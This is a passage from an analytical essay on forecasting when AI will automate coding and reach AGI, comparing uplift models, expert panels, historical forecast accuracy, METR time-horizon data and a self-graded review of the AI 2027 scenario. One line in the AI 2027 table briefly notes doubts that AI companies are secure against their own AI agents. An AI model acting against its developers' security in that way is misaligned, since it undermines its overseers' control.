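The target matters least. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the project's full model, adds only four months, because the excess is growing fast by then. The doubling time matters much more, since doubling it doubles the wait. The present uplift matters most when it is close to one. Lowering it from 2x to 1.04x cuts the excess from 1 to 0.04, which takes almost two years of growth to make up.

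Nobody knows the present uplift well. The figure of 1.04x is the bottom of the range METR found in a study, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. METR thought the results were too low, because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April, but people are poor judges of their own uplift. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers using early-2025 tools were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. If the uplift were below one, the formula would give no answer.

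Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, faced the same problem when it studied contributors' work on the coding tool Codex. It could not observe how long an engineer would have taken without AI, so it used language models to estimate the time. It warned that its results were not causal evidence.

The doubling time comes from even less data. Two surveys of Anthropic employees, about seven months apart, gave uplifts of 1.25x and 4x. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's usual trend, and correcting for this raises the doubling time to about 3.5 or 3.6 months. But two points are very few for a trend, and these aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric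 mean.

The AI Futures Project replies that exaggeration by employees doesn't matter unless it has been growing. That is true if employees always overstate the excess over 1x by the same proportion, because the ratio between the surveys stays the same. But Kokotajlo's own estimate for the present is only 2x. If 1.25x was right for September 2025 and 2x was right for August 2026, the excess grew from 0.25 to 1, doubling about once every five and a half months. This rough check supports his choice of five months, which he made partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

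Every row of the table also assumes that uplift keeps growing until it reaches the target. If uplift levelled off at 5x, the formula would still give a date, but the Automated Coder would not arrive. Changing the inputs shows how much the date depends on them, but doesn't test whether the trend will last.

### From faster engineers to no engineers

AI can speed up a team greatly without being able to replace its people. Suppose AI does some share of a team's coding instantly and the engineers do the rest at their old pace. If AI does half, the team works twice as fast. If it does 95%, the team works twenty times as fast, but if the remaining 5% is essential, a company that laid off its engineers would finish nothing.

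A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on the AI Futures Project's update. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift is a fair measure of how much is left. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the tasks that AI learns last may be the hardest, and past progress on easier tasks is a poor guide to how long those will take.

In the same example, steady doubling of the excess means that the share of work AI does follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% without reaching it. The project's full model allows the curve's upper limit to be above 100%, so that the curve reaches 100% on a definite date. The forecasters justify this by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do all coding tasks. They may well be right, but this choice builds in the assumption that automating the last 5% will not take long.

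The full model also allows for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. The forecasters run it many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and count how many runs reach the milestone by each date. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the uplift version gave a median of October 2027, a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031, according to figures another reader quoted. The median is earlier than the simple formula's May 2028 partly because doublings speed up as AI takes over more of the work.

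Uplift gets about half the weight in his forecast, and time horizons and revenue get the rest. For revenue, the forecasters relate the leading AI company's sales to an index of AI ability and guess how large sales would be when the Automated Coder arrives. Sales have grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. Revenue is probably the weakest of the three methods, because a company can sell more of the same product without getting closer to replacing its engineers.

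All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and the project admits that their existing views may have unconsciously biased them. They mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing inputs, but one of them, Eli Lifland, had already seen the simple uplift results when he set his own inputs for that method.

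The forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgement. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. When a reader asked why Lifland's dates were later than Kokotajlo's, he replied that the biggest difference outside the model was probably "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents would lead to full automation. The calculation shows most of the forecasters' assumptions, but the published dates still rely on a good deal of intuition.

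### Why one date is 2028 and another 2050

The two dates refer to different milestones, so at first sight there may be no disagreement at all.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 |
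| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that affordable AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Researcher survey, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Kokotajlo's forecast for the broader milestone, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, shows that the disagreement is real. Such AI is at least as capable as the panel's definition requires, though it need not be on sale or meet a price limit. His median for it, which a reader quoted from the project's website, was about a year after the October 2027 median for the Automated Coder. On his view, the difference between the milestones therefore explains roughly one year of the 22 between 2028 and 2050.

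The panel's answers suggest a much larger share. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Task length would have to double eight more times to reach a working year. If each doubling took four to seven months, AI would meet Kokotajlo's requirement for the Automated Coder between about 2033 and 2035. That would put the panel five to seven years behind him on coding, and the milestones would explain the other 15 to 17 years. This estimate is rough because the panel did not forecast the Automated Coder and may not accept his requirement for it.

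The main disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI can do the coding. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding speeds up AI research, AI then learns to choose good experiments, and the improved research soon produces systems that can do most other intellectual work. Someone who thinks progress in medicine, law or management depends on separate data and years of practical experience will expect a much longer gap between the Automated Coder and AGI. A faster trend in coding would bring that person's date for the Automated Coder closer to the model's, but their dates for AGI could still be decades apart.

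Some of the gap comes from the conditions attached to the forecasts. Since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that progress runs as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel could allow for delays of any kind. The panel's date also includes the time needed to bring the system to market and for most panellists to agree about it. Nobody has estimated how many years these differences add, but because of them the two forecasts disagree somewhat less about the technology than their dates suggest.

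### Ranking the evidence

Sarma and colleagues sorted the signals that forecasters use by how robust they are. These signals included scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the amount of computation and data used to train it.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | More computing power does not guarantee more ability |
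| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
| Timelines getting shorter across several methods | High | Definitions vary and forecasters are not a representative group |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | They may fail if AI designs or training methods change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in the inputs can move them a long way |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Experts disagree about how quickly AI will spread |

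A high rating means that a signal is consistent and independent of the others, not that it has predicted dates accurately. The panel's date of 2050 and Kokotajlo's date of 2028 both belong in the low category.

The high rating for shorter timelines seems too high. Surveys, forecasting websites and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but they are not independent of each other. The AI Futures Project builds METR's time horizons into its model, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about the same horizons, and people on forecasting websites change their predictions when companies release new models. Rapid progress in software could move all of them at once, even if it were weak evidence about other kinds of work. Investment has a similar weakness as evidence, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, because the companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest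 claims about AGI.

The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text of the RAND report under human direction, and the researchers checked and revised their drafts. The researchers found that the drafts sometimes cited papers that did not exist or overstated the certainty of their sources' claims, so each co-author checked every reference before publication. They saw no sign that the errors favoured one side. The ranking is a matter of judgement, and readers can compare it with the reasons given for each rating.

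## How accurate are forecasts that look decades ahead?

Nobody has a record of dating AGI correctly, but a few researchers have checked old forecasts of other things that looked decades ahead. Radical sceptics expect such forecasts to be no more accurate than guesses. Their objection applies to the panel that put AGI at about 2050, because it was looking 24 years ahead. It applies less to Kokotajlo's date of 2028, which was less than two years away when he last calculated it.

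### Bombs and borders

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, again about 21 countries, and also asked which of 40 possible border changes would happen, through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last answers until 2022.

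A country counted as a new nuclear power only if it declared its weapons and tested at least one. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so the three countries accounted for five positive answers to the 42 questions about a 25-year period, or 12%. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, or 23%.

The researchers compared specialists in each subject with highly educated people who worked on other subjects. Averaged over all three horizons, the proliferation experts had a Brier score of 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

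All these scores are much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. If something happens in one case out of ten, a person who always says 0% scores 0.1 without knowing anything about the individual cases. A fairer benchmark is the study's uncertainty term, which is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. This is the score of someone who knows how often the events happen overall and gives that figure every time. Dividing a forecaster's score by this term gives the share of the error that remains, and one minus that share measures the forecaster's skill.

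| Group | Brier score | Uncertainty term | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
| Proliferation non-experts | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Border experts | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Border non-experts | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Every group had some skill, and the proliferation experts had about twice as much as any other group. These percentages slightly overstate that skill because they combine the three horizons, which gives forecasters credit for knowing the obvious fact that more will happen in 25 years than in five. A stricter test compares them with a hypothetical forecaster who knows the exact base rate for each period, though nobody could have known those rates in advance.

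| Subject and horizon | Score from knowing the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, the proliferation experts still removed about half of the error, while both groups of border forecasters removed only about an eighth. As the horizon lengthened, error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

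*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, measured only discrimination. The measure can be read as the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so guessing scores 50%. The proliferation experts scored 98% on five-year forecasts and 97% on 25-year forecasts. The non-experts fell from 93% to 89%, and accuracy on borders fell from 86% to 75%, which is still well above guessing.

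The forecasts for individual countries suggest what the proliferation experts knew that the non-experts didn't. On average, the experts gave North Korea a 72% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons over 25 years, while the non-experts gave it 52%. The experts gave lower chances than the non-experts to Iraq (37% against 49%) and Taiwan (1% against 7%). Etel Solingen, one of the commentators, suspected that the non-experts had relied on the theory that insecure states will arm themselves if they can. Specialists also considered sanctions and domestic politics, which had stopped many countries that could have built a bomb. In 1963 John F. Kennedy had projected 25 or more nuclear powers, but sixty years later there were nine.

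Another commentator, Daniel Treisman, proposed a more general explanation. A bomb programme has well-defined requirements, whereas borders change for reasons that differ from case to case. He argued that expertise helps most with moderately regular processes, because everyone can forecast a very regular process and nobody can forecast a very irregular one. He also gave the effect of economic development on democracy as an example of something easier to forecast over the long term than the short term. A slow cause may have little visible effect in any given year but a large one over decades.

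### How much the study proves

Only 15 of the forecasters were proliferation experts, by their own description. They spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything below 5% to zero, so 65% of all the answers were zero. A country with a 4% chance and one with no chance were therefore recorded the same way.

Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. The proliferation results depend on only three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The outcomes could easily have been different. Both groups gave Iran roughly even odds of testing a bomb by the end of the 25 years, and it did not. The experts kept their lead when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had tested one.

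In 1997, experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while non-experts put it at 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. A single outcome can't show which group judged the risk better. The same problem affects AI timelines, because someone who gives AGI almost no chance in any year will get an excellent score every year until it arrives.

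The study still counts against the view that long-range political forecasting is always futile, because experts who knew nothing useful would have been very unlikely to pick out the right countries so well. But one small study of one period can't show that experts can do this reliably, and the border results leave plenty of room for doubt. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, which is a modest reason to trust a panel's combined date more than one panellist's.

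### Extending a cost curve

Technology forecasters have long records of the same quantity, which political forecasters mostly lack. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the costs of dozens of technologies, including transistors, solar panels, milk and industrial chemicals. They assumed that each technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes by a steady percentage every year, plus a random shock. The shocks last, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the starting point for all later years.

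The model gives a formula for how large the errors should be. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, and the typical yearly shock has size *K*. Leaving aside a correction for not knowing *K* exactly, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is:

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term accounts for shocks that accumulate over time. The *τ*²/*m* term accounts for error in the estimated trend, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it looks. With five yearly changes of data, the sum *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one 20 years ahead, so the squared error grows tenfold and the typical error roughly triples. With 16 yearly changes, the 20-year figure falls from 100 to 45.

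This is much slower growth than the doubling error in Beyerchen's pendulum. An error that doubled every five years would be eight times as large at 20 years as at five. On a logarithmic scale, the error in cost forecasts grows steadily, more like the error of the slow clock, but this still means that the range of possible prices widens by a larger and larger factor.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from many past dates. For each forecast they used only the previous five yearly changes, looked up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with what happened, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. They checked whether the errors were as large as the formula predicted, not whether each forecast was right or wrong. This tests whether a forecaster using the formula would state the uncertainty accurately.

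The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, once the researchers allowed for good and bad years tending to come in runs. Without that allowance, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. The researchers chose the size of the allowance to fit the errors, which partly explains the match, but it is impressive that one value worked for 20 horizons. At horizons of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

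In 2013, for example, solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, after their price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The formula gives a median forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a two-thirds chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents and a 5% chance that the price will be no lower than in 2013. An energy ministry could use that forecast, but the top of its likely range is about eight times the bottom, even with 33 years of data.

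The test also benefited somewhat from hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole record. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. American experts had underestimated its cost by a factor of about three for decades, and a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. The results therefore show how steadily costs fall in technologies that do improve, but not how to recognize those technologies at the start.

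A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared this method with one that predicts costs from the total amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Agreement between them was therefore weak evidence that either was right, and agreement among Kokotajlo's three methods may be weak evidence too.

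### Whether and when

Cost curves don't cover most of what an army wants to know, such as whether a new kind of weapon will exist. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) of the US Army Research Laboratory extracted 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s. The sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. One forecast was that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

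Ten senior army scientists judged the statements, with at least four judging each one. They counted a technology as real if anyone in a technologically developed country had built and qualified a working system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. Most judged the robot scout forecast entirely true and gave half marks to a forecast of combat aircraft with tilting rotors. The average score for all 81 statements was 0.76.

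Forecasts about sensors, communications, cyberwar and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications proved correct, compared with less than half in other fields. The study's author thought steady trends in computing were already visible in 1967. This pattern is encouraging for AI forecasters because AI also depends on computing.

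However, 0.76 does not measure calibration, because the original writers had often said only that something was possible if research went well, and Kott and Perconti turned these statements into flat predictions. A writer who thought a weapon had a 30% chance of appearing got full marks if it did. Kott and Perconti also had no baseline, such as the score of someone who assumed that every weapon then under study would work by 2020. They thought it was a more serious limitation that they had not counted the technologies that appeared but that no one in their sample had predicted.

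Their standard was also generous about time, since a forecast for 2020 counted as correct even if the technology had arrived in 2005. They report a stricter 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the horizon, or six years for a forecast 20 years ahead. Only 14% of forecasts reaching more than a decade ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39% of shorter ones. A forecasting project called TechCast reported much better results, but it was checking its own forecasts. Its dates for events ten years ahead were typically off by no more than one year in one direction or three years in the other.

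The studies covered different forecasts, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference between 76% and 14%. But predicting that something will exist by a certain year is clearly much easier than predicting when it will arrive. Under the stricter standard, the panel's forecast of 2050 would count as correct if AGI arrived between about 2043 and 2057. The median panellist would consider that less likely than not, because they gave only a 50% chance to the wider range of 2039 to 2065, even assuming that AGI arrives this century.

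### Lists of failures and lists of successes

Freedman's history of mistaken predictions about war seems hard to reconcile with a score of 0.76, partly because he collected memorable cases. Suppose people made 1,000 predictions about war and 80% were right. A historian who wanted 100 striking failures would have 200 to choose from. If only 20% were right, there would be 800, and the book might look much the same. A list of failures shows that people can be badly wrong, but not how often they are, so supporting Freedman's remark that forecasters get it wrong "virtually without exception" requires counting the successes too.

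Reviewers of Freedman's book noticed accurate forecasters he had left out or passed over quickly. Schake wanted to read more about people such as Charles Dunlap, a military lawyer who described in 1996 how the United States would lose future wars. In the same roundtable, Gallagher named the diplomat George Kennan, who understood the Soviet Union unusually well. Freedman also gave little space to some failures that would have supported his argument. Heather Roff complained that he had said almost nothing about Korea and Vietnam, where American faith in technology had led to some of the worst misjudgements.

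Freedman could also reply that he was interested in predictions that influenced governments. A forecast that persuades a cabinet to start a war matters more than many correct ones that nobody read. That is a good reason to study his cases and for planners to fear confident forecasts, but it still doesn't provide an error rate.

Lists of successes are no better. Newspapers praised Isaac Asimov in 2014 for the accuracy of predictions he had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored them. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall that the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and wrote in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Readers could see this as a remarkable anticipation of the AI boom or as a warning against extending curves, and one case can't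 settle the matter.

It can be hard even to decide whether a prediction succeeded or failed. The political scientist John Mearsheimer warned in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale violence, and many people later counted this as a failure. Poast points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that Mearsheimer had assumed in a footnote that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That goes too far, because the forecast was never tested if its condition was never met.

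Researchers who systematically score forecasts avoid picking famous cases, but they still choose what to include. Tetlock chose slow-moving subjects, and Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved. Kott and Perconti excluded vague statements, secret technologies and all predictions about how armies would fight, though they thought many of the predictions about fighting had been perceptive. Their sample therefore leaves out most of what Freedman wrote about. Their results mostly agree with him, since he had already said that hardware is easier to anticipate than politics.

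Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many old forecasts were too imprecise to score. It also notes that even a precise forecast may be impossible to score because nobody reliably collects the relevant figure any longer. Forecasters who wrote precisely may also have been more careful, or they may have chosen easier questions. Either would make the scored forecasts more accurate than the rest, though nobody knows by how much.

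### Which of these an AI timeline resembles

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AGI depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology changes over long periods. For example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but expects new ones to take over and keep overall progress exponential. The cost data show that trends in single technologies often last for a couple of decades, but not that a successor will always arrive in time.

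The inputs to AI, such as the price of computing power, most closely match Farmer and Lafond's curves, and forecasts of them deserve similar trust. Measures of AI ability are a more doubtful match. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks, with a typical shock about three-quarters the size of the yearly improvement. METR's time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a faster improvement than that of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's data. If time horizons followed the same pattern, a two-year forecast based on six years of data would typically be off by about a year and a half in either direction.

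That error comes from the trend alone. An AI forecaster also has to guess what level of ability counts as the milestone, a step that forecasting solar panel prices doesn't require.

Only a few organisations can afford to build the most advanced AI, and their spending is hard to hide, so forecasting it may resemble forecasting nuclear proliferation. But by 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so experts knew what a programme needed and only had to judge who would go through with it. Nobody has built AGI, and AI researchers disagree about what it still requires, so their expertise may not give them the same advantage.

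A timeline that reaches 2050 must also allow for wars, export bans, financial crises and changes of government, any of which could slow AI development or speed it up. Like border changes, these events can have many unrelated causes. Expertise in AI may help no more in forecasting them than expertise in secession helped in forecasting border changes.

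## How AI forecasts have fared so far

The oldest AI forecasts that anyone can score are predictions of human-level machines. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions that gave a date, the earliest from 1950. More than a third put the arrival of such machines 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' dates were much like everyone else's. In 1965, for example, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By 2012, many of the predicted dates had passed without human-level machines arriving.

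Sceptics often say that AI has been twenty years away for sixty years. The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust the methods behind them, which were mostly intuition. But they are little evidence about whether human-level AI will ever arrive, because predictions fail for inventions that come late as well as for those that never come. Among today's forecasts, the expert panel's cautious date of 2050 fits the old pattern of placing AI about twenty years away much better than Kokotajlo's 2028 does.

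### Test scores and a gold medal

In 2021, forecasters began answering narrower questions that a judge could settle within a few years. That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, sponsored a contest to predict AI systems' scores on four benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems, and the forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025.

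They also predicted a score of 57.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but the actual score was 67.5%. Progress on recognizing actions in video was slightly faster than they expected. The only score that fell short of the forecast was on a test of whether image classifiers can correctly label images altered to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI and other fields. Three years later, it checked what probability each group had given to results as good as those that actually occurred.

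| Result | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The superforecasters' median forecast for this was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Their probabilities have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

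One low figure in the table would be weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a calibrated forecaster gives less than 10% to a tenth of the results that occur. But the superforecasters gave about 20% or less to all four results. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about once in 600 tournaments if the questions were unrelated, and once in five if the results were perfectly correlated. The actual frequency is somewhere between the two, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four tests.

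The superforecasters did worse than the specialists here, despite their excellent record on politics. They may have relied on their habit of expecting dramatic change less often than enthusiasts do, which usually serves them well.

### The horizon forecasts of 2026

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the experts were in effect expecting a doubling about every seven months, which was the average rate from 2019 to 2025.

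On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A further 10% rise in almost eight months would be enough to reach the experts' figure. Their median date of 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours also looks late. Reaching eight hours from 3 hours 6 minutes takes fewer than one and a half doublings, which would be complete by early 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The superforecasters had said 2028 and the public 2037.

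Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model, made her own forecast on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to 15 to 40 hours. The record then was about five hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). METR's margin of error was 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She was more impressed that the model could, at least some of the time, solve 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

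METR's next major measurement came on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) described the longest tasks as about a working week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

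By that measurement, Cotra's January forecast was good and her March correction was too high. The comparison isn't exact, because METR had changed the tasks and the year had six weeks left. Still, Cotra is well informed, and she seems to have overcorrected after deciding she had underestimated AI. That is a reason to be wary of fixing the bias in AI forecasts by moving every date earlier.

A simple extrapolation would also have worked, provided the forecaster chose the right rate. In March 2025 the best 50% horizon was about 50 minutes. By November 2026 it would have reached about six hours if it doubled every seven months, or almost 27 hours if it doubled every four. A forecaster using either rate would have been right to expect rapid growth, but the two forecasts differ more than fourfold after only twenty months.

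### Why the measurements are getting worse

In a March analysis, METR (2026) showed that its time-horizon estimates depended heavily on a few tasks. Its test set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so it had few tasks long enough to test the best models. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

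The human times are uncertain too, because METR's researchers had to guess the length of some tasks, and about a fifth of such guesses were off by more than a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have been overestimated, just as the highest score in an exam often includes some luck. This probably makes the best models' 50% horizons look longer than they are.

These choices can change the apparent rate of progress. Growth from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling every seven or eight months, while starting from 7 hours 11 minutes implies a doubling in less than five. Neither is a good estimate, because each uses only two models and compares different task sets. But a reader who compared two headlines could easily conclude that progress had slowed.

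METR's doubling time is more reliable because it comes from many models. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

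Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons took place in this easier range, so it is a poor guide to later growth.

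Better measurement will take a lot of specialists' time. For example, METR would need 3,200 hours of it to have two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. The tasks might not stay useful for long, since Sarma and colleagues report that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

### A question that nobody can score properly

The panel's 2025 question about slow, moderate and rapid progress asked panellists to predict shares of a future vote, not probabilities. The institute has corrected its wording, but the answers remain hard to interpret. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance of changes so dramatic that every panellist will choose "rapid" in 2030, and a 49% chance that none will. The panellist could reasonably answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely share, so readers cannot tell from the number alone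 how confident the panellist was.

Even the survey's "slow" progress scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots that could make coffee in some homes. Panellists who expected less had to choose it as the closest match. One critic thought this scenario was close to AGI, while one of the survey's authors said some people believed it had already happened. The vote in 2030 will therefore depend partly on how people read the descriptions, and a forecaster could score worse for reading them differently from the rest of the panel.

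### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and four co-authors, April 2025) is easier to grade because it gives dates for many specific events. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. The first checks went badly. In August 2025, commenters on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that AI systems were behind the scenario on time horizons and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

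A year later the AI Futures Project graded the scenario itself. The table combines its findings with the two earlier misses.

| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| Coding automation dominates early 2026 | Very close, in the authors' view |
| Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones | About right; one index put the gap at four months but may understate it |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Still plausible, though the authors are unsure |
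| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month |
| The 80% time horizon reaches about four hours by the end of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026 and 3.1 in May |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal staff | The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI can, partly because neither is secure against its own AI agents |
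| The public becomes much more concerned with AI | No change in the survey the authors used; they call this their biggest error |

Overall, the project judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At that speed, the world was two to five months behind the scenario sixteen months after its publication.

The authors graded their own predictions, and their choices affected the result. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 because those were old, which seems to have removed the SWE-bench miss. They also left out China's largest AI company because they had too little data on its computing power. Both decisions may be sensible, and the authors disclosed them, but an assessment by someone with no stake in the result, using rules fixed in April 2025, would be more trustworthy.

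Progress can lag behind the *AI 2027* scenario even if its authors forecast well. One of them explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for the explosion in AI progress had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors expected it later still. The same author suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. If so, progress should be slower than the scenario about four times in five, though the title gave readers little hint of this.

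In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it projected that AI would speed up progress less along the way. Eleven months later, evidence of such a speedup surprised the group. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

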